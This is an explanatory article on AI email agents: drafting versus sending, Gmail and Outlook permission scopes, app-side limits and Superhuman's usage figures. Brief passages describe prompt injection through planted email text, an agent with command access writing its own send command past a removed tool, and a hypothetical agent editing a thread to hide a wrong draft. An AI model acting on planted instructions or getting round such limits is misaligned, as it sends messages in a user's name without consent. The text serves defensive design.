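# AI assistants that draft and send email and messages

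## From suggested replies to assistants that send

An inbox agent is a program that reads a person's mail or messages and drafts or sends replies in that person's name. It runs on a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Google and Microsoft have built inbox agents into Gmail and Outlook, smaller firms sell mail programs designed around them, and some general-purpose assistants can connect to mailboxes run by other companies. Most agents only save drafts, which the account holder can edit or delete before anything is sent. Since 2026, several widely used agents have also been able to send messages themselves.

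Letting an assistant send messages instead of only saving drafts is a tiny technical change, but it matters to the account holder. A person who reviews a draft before sending it can notice that it names the wrong day or is addressed to the whole mailing list. Whether people do notice such errors, and what assistants send when nobody checks, are empirical questions.

### One message, five degrees of automation

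Suppose a client emails a consultant to ask if they can move Thursday's meeting to next week. Replying involves deciding that the message needs an answer, writing the answer, and sending it. The consultant can hand these tasks to her software one at a time.

With a *suggested phrase*, the mail program shows a few short answers under the client's message ("Sure, that works", "Sorry, I can't") or finishes a sentence the consultant has begun to type. She has already opened the message and decided that it needs a reply. The software supplies some or all of the words, and she sends them.

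In a *draft on request*, the program writes the whole message from an instruction. The consultant types something like "say yes and offer Tuesday or Wednesday afternoon", and the program turns that into a polite letter. Microsoft's *Draft an email message with Copilot in Outlook* describes the steps in Outlook. The user types a prompt, and Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, generates the text. The user reviews it, asks for another tone or length if needed, selects "Keep it", edits the text, and only then selects Send. The consultant still decides that a reply is due and what the answer is, and she sends the message herself.

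A *proactive draft* is a reply written before the user has opened the message or asked for one. The consultant opens the client's request and finds a finished answer below it, agreeing to the move and proposing Tuesday at ten. The software has now determined that the message needs a reply and has chosen both the answer and the wording, so she decides only whether to send it. The mail program Superhuman sells this feature. Microsoft planned a version for Outlook that would offer three ready-made replies to each message likely to need one, according to a roadmap entry copied in Cloudscout's *Outlook* (2025). In November 2025 Microsoft marked the entry as cancelled, although the accompanying text mentioned only a pause.

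Under *per-message approval*, the agent sends messages but must get the user's consent for each one. Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out tasks across Microsoft's office programs, works this way by default. If the consultant asks it to sort out her week, Cowork might find the client's request, conclude that the task calls for a reply, and write one. According to Microsoft, Cowork then shows her a preview of the email and waits for her to choose Send or Cancel. Microsoft's instructions for Cowork also describe an "Approve All" button, which lets all pending approvals proceed at once. This strains the definition of per-message approval, because several messages could be sent with one click.

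*Standing permission* is consent given once that lets the agent send later messages without asking. Cowork offers a limited form of this. A menu beside the Send button includes "Don't ask again", which skips the prompt for similar actions in the current conversation, and a side panel lists the permissions granted this way. With a wider permission, the agent could read the request, settle on Tuesday, and write and send the reply while the consultant is on a plane. Her one decision would then cover a whole class of messages she hasn't seen. How much this differs from approving each message depends on her as much as on the product, because someone who presses Send forty times a day without reading isn't checking the messages either.

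### Smart Reply and Smart Compose

Google's Smart Reply brought suggested phrases to a large public. In *Smart Reply*, Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) had found that about a quarter of the replies in several million pairs of emails and replies had 20 tokens (words or punctuation marks) or fewer. Replies that short seemed worth suggesting to people typing on a phone.

Smart Reply first used a small neural network to estimate whether an incoming message was likely to get a reply from a mobile device. The network learned from messages that people had or had not answered, and it considered factors such as whether the sender was in the recipient's address book. This stage filtered out newsletters, automatic notices and messages on sensitive topics, and Smart Reply offered suggestions on only about 11% of messages.

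For those, a larger network scored possible answers. If *o* is the original message and *R* the set of permitted responses, the system looked for

r* = argmax P(r | o), over all r in R

or in words, the permitted response with the highest probability given that message. The network computed this probability word by word, each word conditional on the message and on the words before it.

Restricting suggestions to *R* was important because a model trained on real mail picks up the writers' habits, and the engineers did not want it to suggest "thanks hon!" or "Leave me alone". They therefore built *R* in advance from the most frequent anonymised sentences in users' mail, used a learning algorithm to group these by intent (thanking, declining, asking for a time), and had human raters check the grouping.

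Smart Reply then had to choose three answers to show, but the best-scoring ones tended to be the same answer in different words, usually yes. For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" all ten top candidates were acceptances, even after a correction that ranked very generic phrases lower. Kannan and colleagues suspected that people who decline prefer less direct wording. Smart Reply allowed only one answer per intent, and it added a refusal by rule if the leading answers were positive and none of the top three was a refusal. When the engineers switched off this whole stage, the rate at which users clicked on a suggestion fell by about 7.5%. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017), a follow-up on the scoring stage, kept the same sequence of deciding whether to suggest replies, finding around a hundred good candidates and reducing them to three.

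In 2016, Smart Reply assisted with 10% of all mobile replies in Inbox, a Gmail app that Google has since closed. This figure, from Google's own engineers, measures use, not whether the replies were appropriate. The network that scored possible replies had only the text of the incoming message. When a sender offered Tuesday or Wednesday, it ranked "I can do Tuesday" first and included "I can do either" in its top ten. It had no access to a calendar, so the user had to determine which reply was true.

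With Smart Compose, Gmail began offering to finish users' sentences as they wrote. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that runs again on almost every keystroke, with a target of responding in under 60 milliseconds 90% of the time. The model uses the subject line, the previous email, the date and time, and the writer's regional settings, and it shows a suggestion only when its confidence passes a threshold. By Google's count, Smart Compose saved users from typing over a billion characters a week.

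In tests on held-back mail, Chen and colleagues also found that longer suggestions were less likely to match what the writer had typed. For the largest model in one comparison, one-word suggestions matched 85% of the time and five-word suggestions 44%. A mismatch isn't necessarily an error, since most sentences have several good endings. With Smart Compose, the writer sees suggestions a few words at a time and can keep typing to ignore any that differ from what they meant to write.

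*Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) summarises an experiment by Fu and colleagues that compared suggestions for single sentences with suggestions for whole emails. People who received whole emails shifted from writing to editing and finished faster, while those who received sentences kept a greater sense of agency and wrote more original content.

AI-written emails became common after 2023, when Google and Microsoft both announced tools that write a whole message from a prompt, a short instruction in plain words. Smart Reply had chosen from a fixed set of answers that raters reviewed in advance. The newer tools write new text for each prompt, so the first person to read a draft is now usually the sender.

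### Gmail, Outlook and messaging apps in 2026

In January 2026, Google made Help Me Write, which drafts or polishes an email on request, available to users without a paid plan (*Gmail is entering the Gemini era*). It also replaced Smart Reply with Suggested Replies, which use the context of the conversation and imitate the user's style. In Google's example, an aunt asks whether she should bring cake instead of pie, and Gmail drafts an answer that the user can refine before approving. Google first gave AI Inbox, a view that picks out to-dos and important senders, to selected testers. By October, it was extending AI Inbox to eligible paying users, according to GadgetBond's *Google rolls out AI Inbox and Gmail Live to paid users* (2026). AI Inbox is mainly a briefing, but it also takes over part of the decision about which messages need attention.

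The "free for everyone" release began only in the United States and in English. In May, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*, free personal accounts still had Help Me Write only in the United States, while paying customers could use it worldwide in eight languages. Business accounts followed a separate schedule. In February, *More personalized and proactive assistance in Gmail coming to business customers* (Barnes, 2026) announced a personalised version for companies in a test programme. In November, Google (2026) began giving all adult users of Workspace, its package for firms and schools, the version without personalisation, which is on by default.

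It is harder to establish how much people rely on these drafts. According to an internal Google figure reported in *Google takes first steps toward an AI product* (Munis, 2026), 70% of business users who used Help Me Write in Gmail or Google Docs took its suggestion. The figure combines two products and appears to count people rather than drafts, so it could include someone who accepted only one draft in twenty, or someone who accepted a draft and then rewrote it completely.

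Besides drafting from a prompt, Outlook has a chat in which the user and Copilot work on a message together. It can also rate each arriving email as high, normal or low priority and give a reason (Microsoft, *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Outlook*). In April 2026, Microsoft announced "agentic" features, which let Copilot carry out actions itself (Sareen, 2026, *Copilot in Outlook*). These include sorting mail and rescheduling conflicting appointments, and Microsoft is releasing them through Frontier, its preview programme (Mitchell, 2026, *Microsoft adds agentic Copilot tools to Outlook inbox*).

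Mail sorting has its own approval rule. Microsoft lets Copilot archive or delete up to five messages on command without asking again, and Copilot shows a confirmation card only for larger batches. Sorting actions do not include sending, but if Copilot misunderstands a command and deletes the client's request, she will not get an answer.

Other parts of Copilot can also send email. In Copilot Chat, the general chat window, the user can ask for an email, edit the text and recipients, and press Send without opening Outlook. Microsoft's support page lists this feature as limited to Frontier users, but a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes it as on by default for everyone with a Copilot licence. One of the two is presumably out of date. Cowork, which sends after approval, is available for both personal and work accounts, according to Microsoft's *Get started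 with Cowork*. Microsoft has also begun to preview Scout, an "always-on" agent that can act for the user in Outlook and other programs. ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 Compliance Digest September 2026* (2026) describes it as off until an administrator enables it. Anthropic's assistant Claude has also gone from reading Gmail to sending from it.

Chat apps have partly followed the same path. Apple's Messages has offered suggested replies since 2024, and in 2025 WhatsApp introduced Writing Help, which rewords a message the user has started. In both apps, the user still sends the message. In Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat app, Cowork can post messages itself, with the same approval dialog it uses for email.

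### How an agent makes a draft

An agent needs a scope before it can do anything in a mailbox. A scope is a named permission that a user or administrator grants to an app, and it sets what the app may do there, such as read or send messages. A typical agent then reads the thread, looks up what else it needs, imitates the user's style, writes the draft, and saves it, and each step can introduce a different kind of error.

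A model can misread a confusing thread. If the client's meeting has moved once before, the model may mistake the older date for the current one and use it in the reply. Some mail is also inaccessible to assistants. Copilot in Outlook cannot open messages with certain kinds of encryption, and it works only on a user's primary mailbox, so it may miss a promise that a colleague made from a shared mailbox. A sender can also plant instructions in an email for the model to follow, an attack known as prompt injection.

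An assistant may also need facts from outside the thread. The personalised Help Me Write that Barnes announced draws on past emails, chats and files in Google Drive; his example is a status report for a manager, with dates and budgets. To answer the client, an agent also needs the consultant's calendar. When Gemini, Google's AI model, answers questions from the side panel in Gmail, it can give information only about events on the primary calendar, according to Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail*. If the consultant keeps her teaching hours on a second calendar, Tuesday at ten will look free even if she is teaching then. Microsoft warns that Cowork may produce inaccurate information when its sources are incomplete or outdated. The Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Outlook* (2025) entry records that Outlook now lets users look at the sources behind a draft before they send it. This helps users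 catch a wrong document but is much less useful for noticing that the right one is missing.

The agent bases its style on the user's past writing. Munis writes that Gmail's head of product told reporters the software analyses past emails for the user's writing style, typical greetings and sign-offs. If a consultant opens every note to her colleagues with "Hiya", the agent may open a letter to a client the same way. That mistake is easy to spot, but good imitation may be the greater hazard because a false statement would then be written in the same style as her accurate ones.

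The model writes text that is likely, which may not be true. It may invent a reason for the delay if the thread doesn't contain one, or offer a meeting time when it hasn't found a firm slot. Smart Reply's tendency to suggest saying yes was an early, mild case. Vague instructions make the problem worse. For example, "sort this out with the client" leaves open whether the consultant wants to move the meeting at all.

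Even a well-written reply can go wrong at the last step, when the assistant saves or sends it. The reply may go to everyone on the thread when only the client should get it, so Microsoft tells Cowork's users to check the recipients as well as the content. A saved draft can also become outdated. If the agent writes at nine that Tuesday is free and a colleague books the slot at eleven, the draft will be wrong when the consultant opens it after lunch.

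She can catch a wrong greeting by reading the draft, but to catch the wrong Thursday she has to go back to the thread, and to catch the double booking she has to open both her calendars. She wanted the agent to save her this work, so it is the part of the review she has the most reason to skip.

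## What Gmail and Outlook let a program do: drafting and sending permissions

A draft that the consultant hasn't checked does no harm in her Drafts folder as long as the agent can't send it. Outlook lets a user permit a program to write drafts without permitting it to send them. Gmail has no equivalent, because every scope that lets a program save a draft also lets it send mail. A company that sells a Gmail agent can still promise that the agent will only draft, but the company's own software, rather than Gmail, has to enforce that limit.

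### Scopes and tokens

Programs made by other companies usually reach a mailbox through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that the mail service accepts from software. Gmail has its own API. Outlook's is part of Microsoft Graph, which also covers calendars, files and Teams. When a user connects an agent to their account, Google or Microsoft shows them the scopes, or permissions, that the agent is requesting. If the user agrees, the service issues an access token, a string of characters that the agent must include with every command. The server rejects any command that the token's scopes don't cover.

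The language model normally doesn't handle the token. It produces text that can include requests to use tools, such as one for saving a draft. Ordinary code in the app reads the request, adds the token and passes the command to the mail server. A rule against sending can therefore be enforced on the server, through the scopes, or in the app, through its code and the list of tools it offers the model.

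The table shows the narrowest general scope for each action, according to Google's and Microsoft's published definitions. Microsoft mostly calls its scopes "permissions".

| Action | Gmail | Microsoft Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Read messages | gmail.readonly | Mail.Read |
| Create and edit drafts | gmail.compose | Mail.ReadWrite |
| Send a saved draft | gmail.compose | Mail.Send |
| Write and send in one step | gmail.send | Mail.Send |
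| Delete received mail | gmail.modify (to the bin only) | Mail.ReadWrite |
| Draft without being able to send | No such scope | Mail.ReadWrite without Mail.Send |

Google describes the gmail.compose scope as "Manage drafts and send emails". The wider gmail.modify scope adds reading, and the widest scope adds permanent deletion. Programs that connect through the older mail protocols need the widest scope, according to Google's *Restricted Scopes*. One of these protocols, IMAP, can save a draft but has no command to send it. Google grants access to IMAP together with SMTP, which sends mail.

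Gmail also has a scope for add-ons, which are small programs that run in a panel beside the open message. An add-on can use this scope only while the user is interacting with it, so an agent that works overnight can't rely on it. Even this scope covers both drafting and sending.

Google reviews apps more strictly the more user data their scopes expose. It classes gmail.send as "sensitive" and gmail.compose as "restricted", the strictest class. A company that stores data from restricted scopes on its servers must also pass a security assessment. A program that can only send email therefore gets a lighter review than one that saves drafts, presumably because gmail.compose lets a program read the user's existing drafts, which may be private, while gmail.send doesn't let it read anything. This ranking makes sense as a measure of privacy risk, but it ignores the harm a wrong message can do once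 sent.

This order left at least one product able to send email but not create drafts. In Pipedream's *Can You Create a Draft with a Gmail Action*, a support thread from a service that links apps together, someone asked for an action that would save an email as a draft without sending it. The answer was that Pipedream's main Gmail app couldn't do this, because Google treated drafting as more sensitive and Pipedream did not yet have the scope. The difference matters less for inbox agents. An agent that reads threads needs gmail.readonly, which is itself restricted, so its maker faces the strict review anyway. The lighter class mainly benefits programs that send email without reading replies.

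Microsoft's Mail.ReadWrite permission lets a program create, read, update and delete mail, but not send it. Sending requires Mail.Send. Both permissions have delegated and application versions. The delegated version lets a program act on behalf of a signed-in user. The application version needs no signed-in user and by default gives access to every mailbox in the organisation, so a program with application-level Mail.Send can send mail as any employee. Only an administrator can grant the application version, and they can restrict it to particular mailboxes.

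An agent can write proactive drafts while the consultant is asleep without the application version of Mail.ReadWrite. It can combine the delegated version with offline_access, which keeps the app's access going when she isn't using it and adds no further powers.

### The same drafting agent in Gmail and Outlook

Suppose the consultant wants an agent that answers routine mail overnight, saves every reply as a draft and sends nothing. The client's request to move Thursday's meeting arrives at eleven in the evening. These are the commands involved, with the scope each one needs:

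1. **Read the thread.** In Gmail, the agent uses threads.get under gmail.readonly. In Outlook, it fetches the messages under Mail.ReadWrite, which includes reading.
2. **Create the draft.** In Gmail, it uses drafts.create under gmail.compose. In Outlook, it posts the text to /me/messages under Mail.ReadWrite, or uses a variant that starts the draft as a reply.
3. **Send the draft.** In Gmail, the command is drafts.send, which works under gmail.compose. In Outlook, it is /me/messages/{id}/send, which needs Mail.Send.

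The agent should stop after the second step. The first two steps require gmail.readonly and gmail.compose in Gmail, or Mail.ReadWrite in Outlook, and she grants only those permissions. Suppose the client's message ends with "please confirm tonight", and the model concludes it should send the reply.

Outlook's server rejects the request to send if the agent lacks the Mail.Send permission. Microsoft lists Mail.Send as the permission for sending an existing draft and lists no higher permission that would work instead. The command that writes and sends a message in one step also needs Mail.Send, so the agent can't avoid the requirement by skipping the draft. The reply is still in the Drafts folder in the morning, where the consultant can see that the agent has offered a time when she is teaching.

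In Gmail, the server sends the reply, because Google accepts the same gmail.compose scope for drafts.send. The consultant granted that scope and the token is valid, so only the agent's own software can stop the message.

But Mail.ReadWrite also lets the Outlook agent delete the client's message and everything else in the mailbox. The Gmail agent can't delete or change received mail with its two scopes, but it can email anyone in the consultant's name. Neither service offers a drafts-only permission. For most people the Outlook arrangement is probably safer, since they can often restore a deleted message but can't take back one that a client has read. Someone whose mailbox is a legal record might prefer the Gmail arrangement.

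Gmail and Outlook also differ when an agent's maker later adds sending to the product. In Outlook, the app has to request Mail.Send, so someone sees the new request and can refuse it. In Gmail, an app that already has gmail.compose can start sending after an ordinary software update, without a new consent screen. The original consent screen mentions sending, but Gmail shows the same line for agents that only draft, so it gives users little indication of whether an agent will send email.

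### Limits inside the app

The simplest way to keep a Gmail agent from sending email is to give the model no tool for it. The app provides tools only for reading threads and saving drafts, and if the model calls any other tool, there is no code to run. A misread thread or a prompt injection can still produce a bad draft, but the agent can't send it.

Some makers include a send tool and attach written conditions to it. OpenWork Labs' *Send an existing Gmail draft* documents one that sends a saved draft unchanged. The description allows actions like this only when the user has explicitly requested them, and it warns that finding or selecting the tool does not count as authorisation. A model with only this text to go by would have to judge whether the user had asked. It will usually be right, but an email could contain a sentence like "Anna asked me to have her assistant confirm this", and a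 model that takes the sentence at face value will treat the condition as met.

An approval dialog is stricter, because the app's code holds the message until the user clicks to approve it. Copilot Cowork's preview and Claude's approval settings both work this way. Nothing the model writes can bypass the dialog, but the user can still approve a wrong message without checking it carefully.

All of these limits guard mainly against errors by the model, rather than faults in the app's code. A developer might connect the "save" button to the wrong command, or the app might lose its connection just after the server has accepted a message and then send it a second time. As a precaution against such duplicates, OpenWork Labs tells users of its tool never to retry automatically when they are unsure whether a command went through. Leaving the send tool off the model's list doesn't protect against bugs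 in code that the model doesn't control, but Outlook's refusal does, because the server rejects the command whatever caused it.

A stolen token is the hardest case for limits in the app, because a thief who copies one can send commands straight to Google or Microsoft and bypass the tool list, the written conditions and the approval dialog. The agent's maker has to keep tokens somewhere, often on its own servers. With a gmail.compose token, the thief can write to the consultant's clients from her real address. A Mail.ReadWrite token doesn't allow sending, but it lets the thief read her whole mailbox, which may be worse. The thief could also use it to change the bank details in a draft invoice and wait for her to send it. Only her own review would catch the change, and she'd have little reason to reread a draft she had approved the day before.

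Some agents, such as OpenClaw, can also run commands on the user's own computer. If the agent can find the stored token, the model may be able to write its own send command, and removing the send tool then does very little to stop it from sending.

A Gmail user who wants the server to block an agent from sending email can grant the agent only gmail.readonly and have it show its drafts in its own window. She copies the text into Gmail and adds the recipients herself, which is slower but makes her look at the address line. A company could instead run a small program between the agent and Gmail that holds the token and passes on only the commands for reading and drafting. The token would still allow sending, so the company would have to protect the program well, but neither the model nor the agent's maker would have the token.

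### Microsoft's changes in 2026

Until now, an Outlook app with Mail.ReadWrite has been able to rewrite messages that someone has already sent or received. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Limits App Access to Sensitive Message Properties* shows this with a short script that replaces the subject and text of the latest message in a Sent Items folder. The article also explains that if an app adds a recipient to a sent message, that person never gets a copy, but anyone who later looks at the message will assume they did. The author worries mainly about the effect on legal searches and compliance checks.

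It also matters for reviewing drafts, because checking a draft against the thread is of little use if the program that wrote the draft can edit the thread. The consultant can catch a wrong date by going back to the client's message. But if an agent (or a thief with its token) had changed "Thursday" to "Tuesday" in that message, the draft would match it and she would find nothing wrong. There is no sign that an inbox agent has ever done this.

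Microsoft is closing this gap. Under its *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026), an app will need a permission from a new group, Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite, to change the subject, body or recipients of a message that isn't a draft. Only an administrator can grant these permissions, which Microsoft intends for special cases such as security software that marks suspicious mail. Apps can still change minor properties, such as whether a message is read, and edit drafts under Mail.ReadWrite, so most drafting agents won't need any changes.

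Microsoft announced the change in March 2026 and will start enforcing it on 31 December. As of early October, the old behaviour still applies and the announced date has not changed. The new rule covers edits but not deletion. An agent with Mail.ReadWrite will still be able to delete the message that would have shown its draft to be wrong, though a missing message is easier to notice than an altered one.

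In the comments under the announcement, a Microsoft product manager explained that the new permissions include everything Mail.ReadWrite allows and advised developers to use them only where their code needs them. In a comment on the Office 365 for IT Pros article, a reader predicted that vendors whose products stop working will tell customers to "just give admin consent for everything and everyone". If that happens, the change will protect fewer mailboxes than Microsoft hopes.

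Microsoft has also changed who may give an app access to a work mailbox. Its reference still lists delegated Mail.ReadWrite as a permission users can grant themselves, but an organisation's consent policy can override this. In August 2025, Microsoft's standard policy began to block employees from granting four file permissions. Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions* reports that the policy blocked 20 more that autumn, for mail, calendars and Teams. Microsoft's *manage app consent policies* lists both Mail.Read and Mail.ReadWrite as blocked, so under the standard policy even an agent that only drafts now needs an administrator's approval. Microsoft (2026) planned to add permissions for contacts and tasks to the blocked list in June and July 2026.

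The policy has large exceptions. Employees can still connect popular mail programs that Microsoft has approved, and apps they connected earlier keep working. Organisations that wrote their own consent policy aren't affected. A firm whose staff connected a dozen agents in early 2025 may therefore still have all of them. The administrator who approves a new agent looks at its maker and permissions, which can keep out a careless vendor but doesn't show whether the agent's drafts will be accurate.

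Exchange Web Services, which is older than Graph, uses a single permission to let an app read, draft and send email from a user's whole Outlook mailbox. Microsoft scheduled the service's retirement to begin on 1 October 2026 and its full retirement to begin on 1 April 2027 (Microsoft, 2026). Until it is gone, administrators can list the apps that may still use it, and an agent on that list can send email regardless of its Graph permissions.

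### Undo Send and delayed sending

Once an agent has sent a message, the consultant can do little about it. Undo Send in Gmail and Outlook works by delaying the message after the user presses Send, for up to 30 seconds in Gmail and up to 10 in Outlook on the web, so that the user can cancel it before it leaves. Outlook can also recall a message after delivery, but only from mailboxes in the sender's own organisation, so the consultant couldn't recall one sent to the client.

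Gmail's Undo Send gives a person a few seconds to cancel an email if they notice a mistake just after sending it. It doesn't help if an agent sends the email while nobody is watching. Emails an agent sends through drafts.send probably aren't delayed anyway, because Google's documentation shows that the command takes a user and a draft and has no delay setting.

According to Microsoft, when an app uses the one-step send command, Outlook saves the message in the Drafts folder and notifies the app that it has accepted the request. The app's part is then over, and the mail server moves the original to Sent Items, applies the organisation's rules and sends copies on towards the recipients.

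The organisation's rules are the last chance to stop the message. They apply to all mail and can reject a message because of its content, so a firm could block any outgoing message that contains a client's account number, whether an employee or an agent wrote it. Such a rule works for text with a recognisable pattern, but it can't catch a reply that offers the wrong day.

The consultant also cannot always rely on her Sent Items folder to show what the agent sent. Outlook keeps a copy of sent messages there by default, but Microsoft documents an option that lets an app using the one-step command turn this off. A well-behaved agent has no reason to do so, but a thief would want to hide what was sent.

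The maker of an agent can build in a longer delay. Nylas, a company that sells developers connections to mailboxes, stores scheduled messages on its own system until they are due. An agent could use such a queue to hold every reply for an hour, giving the consultant time to review them and cancel the bad ones. To schedule messages, Nylas requires permission to send, which means gmail.send for Google accounts and both Mail.ReadWrite and Mail.Send for Microsoft accounts. In Outlook, the consultant would therefore have to grant the sending permission, and the server would no longer block the agent from sending. That block is a stronger protection than the delay.

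If she forgets about a draft, it stays unsent and the client waits, but a scheduled message in the queue goes out anyway. Someone who checks her mail every half hour might reasonably prefer the queue, since it sends replies sooner and still gives her a chance to stop them. Someone on a plane, however, can't review messages that go out during the flight.

### Chat apps

A separate permission for drafting is harder to find in chat. Google's list of restricted scopes includes five for Google Chat, such as chat.messages, chat.readonly and chat.delete, but none for drafts. The list omits scopes in Google's less restrictive classes. But Google classes Gmail drafts as restricted, so a scope for chat drafts would probably be on the list too if one existed.

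An agent without a draft permission can show its proposed message in its own window and post it once the user agrees, as Cowork does in Teams. The agent's app then enforces the limit, as with Gmail, and the limit protects against the same things. If the agent has no permission to post either, the user can copy the text across herself. Features built into the chat app, such as WhatsApp's Writing Help, avoid the problem because they put the text in the box where the user is already typing.

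Some agents can instead operate the user's own chat app by reading the screen and typing into the message box. On a service that has no draft permission, the agent can type a reply and leave it there for her to send, much like a draft. But no scope limits what the agent does, so if it can type a message, it can also send it. It works in a session she has logged into, so the chat service can't easily distinguish its keystrokes from hers. Because the Enter key sends the message in many chat apps, an agent that types a line break between two paragraphs may accidentally post the first before it has written the second.

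## Drafts written before the message is opened: Superhuman's figures on editing

With proactive drafts, a consultant who opens a client's request finds a reply already written below it. Superhuman Mail is a paid email program that works with Gmail and Microsoft accounts. In July 2026, it released a new version of its proactive drafts, Auto Drafts 2.0. The company also published figures on how many of these drafts people send and how many they send unedited.

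### How Auto Drafts works

Rahul Vohra founded Superhuman in 2014 to make a faster mail program for people with crowded inboxes. Grammarly bought it in July 2025 and adopted its name, according to Observer's *How Rahul Vohra's Superhuman Becomes Grammarly's Bet on A.I. Email* (2026). Superhuman says that Instant Reply, a forerunner of Auto Drafts, showed three complete replies under each conversation. The first version of Auto Drafts wrote only follow-ups to unanswered mail, and the next added replies to meeting requests. In *Introducing*, Vohra says version 2.0 drafts a reply to every message that needs one.

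The program can now draft a reply when a message arrives that seems to need one. Superhuman's *Follow Up Faster* explains that the program also writes a follow-up if a client hasn't responded to the consultant's proposal when her reminder falls due.

The drafts draw on the user's other emails, calendar and the web. Vohra quotes a customer whose client had lost the confirmations for two car hire bookings. By the time the customer looked, the program had found the original emails and put the details into a reply. According to Superhuman, Auto Drafts can check all the calendars a user has connected when handling meetings, so it could find the consultant's teaching hours if she had connected her second calendar. Auto Drafts also adapts the greeting, length and formality to the recipient.

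Vohra writes that the drafts update automatically as facts change. This should keep a draft from offering a slot that a colleague has since booked, but it could also mean that the draft the consultant sends at noon differs from the one she read at nine.

Auto Drafts learns about its user by analysing a sample of recent emails when the user first turns on the AI features, according to Superhuman's *Auto Reminders & Auto Drafts*. Users can also write preferences into the settings, such as no meetings on Wednesdays, and add files for it to refer to. It also seems to learn from corrections. *The Agentic Mailroom*, a newsletter essay that relays TechCrunch's hands-on test of the feature, describes a draft that agreed to a meeting after midnight. After a correction, later drafts began to decline similar times.

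That example worked because someone noticed the mistake. If the tester had sent the draft unchanged, the program would have had no correction to learn from, and the reply would have joined the sent mail that later drafts imitate. A false statement could spread the same way. If the consultant sends a reply with the wrong fee, the next draft may use that email as a source.

Earlier attempts were weaker. According to *The Agentic Mailroom*, Vohra said that versions built on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, sounded like an overly enthusiastic AI salesperson. A user on Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, wrote that the automatic response drafts had not been useful to him so far. The essay attributes the improvement to newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic and says the design never changed. But version 2.0 also draws on more information, and a model with access to the calendar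 will suggest better times than one without it.

According to Superhuman's help page, its drafts are "never sent automatically". In Gmail, only Superhuman's own software enforces that promise. In November 2026, the company extended the same approach to Go, its assistant for work across many programs. Dotson (2026), in *Superhuman unveils personal AI assistant and expands Go across entire suite*, reports that Go looks for tasks in the background and answers important emails, with the user's approval. A single approval may now cover a day's worth of mixed tasks instead of one email.

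### What happened to a hundred drafts

Vohra reports that "40% of Auto Drafts are sent within 1 day, and 60% are sent unedited." He doesn't say what the 60% is a share of. *The Agentic Mailroom* treats it as a share of the drafts sent within a day, and says that both figures come from the beta period, when a limited group tried the feature before its release.

On that reading, users sent 40 of every 100 drafts within a day, 24 of them unchanged (40 × 0.6) and 16 after editing (40 × 0.4). The other 60 were still unsent a day later.

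The essay overlooks this when it argues that if 60% of replies are sent without edits, most professional email must be routine. The 60% covers only the drafts that people chose to send. They left most drafts unused, and the software had already selected which messages got a draft.

We could learn more about how people use the feature from the 60 unsent drafts than from the 24 unedited ones, if the company broke them down. Some users probably wrote their own reply. Others may have decided that the message needed no answer, telephoned instead, or sent the draft two days later. Some will not have looked at their mail. Mail programs can distinguish at least some of these cases. Spark, a competing program, deletes an unused draft as soon as the user answers the thread without it, so it must already detect when users write their own reply.

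The 40% also depends on how readily the program writes drafts. Fyxer, another competitor, skips messages that look automated and has a "Response Threshold" setting that controls how many replies it drafts. If a program drafted only answers to simple scheduling requests, people would probably send a high share of them. If it also drafted replies to complaints and contract negotiations, the share would fall even though its scheduling drafts were no worse.

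The figures also depend on what counts as one draft. Auto Drafts offers several options for each message, and *The Agentic Mailroom* describes a main draft with two variations. If Superhuman counted all three separately, users could send at most a third of them, so a figure of 40% suggests that it counts one per message. A user who reads three replies, rejects two and sends the third unchanged would therefore be counted as sending an unedited draft, even though she chose among them.

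All these figures come from Superhuman, and the people who joined the beta may well have been keener on AI drafts than the average customer. Vohra's claim that each draft saves nine minutes is even harder to assess, because he doesn't explain how the company measured it. The company would have to estimate how long each reply would have taken without a draft. He adds that someone who replies to four emails a day saves three hours a week, which is 4 × 9 minutes a day over five working days. If only the drafts people send save time, and they send 40% of them, the program has to write about ten drafts a day to produce those four, and the user also spends some time reading the other six.

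### What an unedited send can mean

Suppose the consultant opens the client's message, finds a draft offering Tuesday at ten, and sends it unchanged. She may have reread the thread and checked her calendars first. She may have skimmed the draft, liked the tone and assumed the time was right. Or she may have seen the client's name and pressed Send without reading further. In all three cases, the company records one draft sent within a day without edits.

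Edits are ambiguous too, because people change drafts for reasons other than accuracy. Before it launched Auto Drafts, Superhuman found that the most common edits to its AI's writing were for voice and tone. Two offices could each start with 100 drafts, five of which contain a wrong date, and send 60 unedited. If people in the first office correct all five dates and adjust the tone of 35 other drafts, they send no wrong dates. If people in the second adjust the tone of 40 drafts that have no errors and don't notice the wrong dates, they send all five of them.

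The two offices differ in their miss rate, the share of faulty drafts that a reviewer sends without correcting the fault. It is 0% in the first office and 100% in the second. An edit rate cannot measure this in any setting, including hospitals where AI drafts replies to patients.

A higher share of unedited sends doesn't necessarily mean that the drafts have become more accurate. The share would also rise if the drafts imitated the user's style better while containing just as many mistakes, or if users came to trust the program and stopped checking its drafts, an example of what psychologists call automation bias.

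Superhuman treats sending as a sign of quality. In *New in Superhuman AI*, Vohra cites the fact that customers send what the AI writes as proof that it writes well, and he says the share of emails sent with AI doubled in 2024 and again in 2025. In *New in Superhuman Mail*, he looked forward to a time when users "wouldn't need to edit at all". Repeated use is some evidence of quality, since people who kept getting embarrassed by their drafts would probably stop sending them. But this applies only to mistakes the sender finds out about, and a client who is quoted too low a fee may not mention it.

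Drafts described as "unedited" may still have been changed, because *The Agentic Mailroom* refers to drafts sent without *manual* editing. Superhuman's help page suggests changing a draft with Write with AI, a tool that rewrites text from an instruction, and Gmail users have also been able to refine drafts this way since July 2026 (Google, 2026). If the consultant types "offer Wednesday instead" and the program makes the change, a count of manual edits might miss it, even though she has corrected the most important fact in the message.

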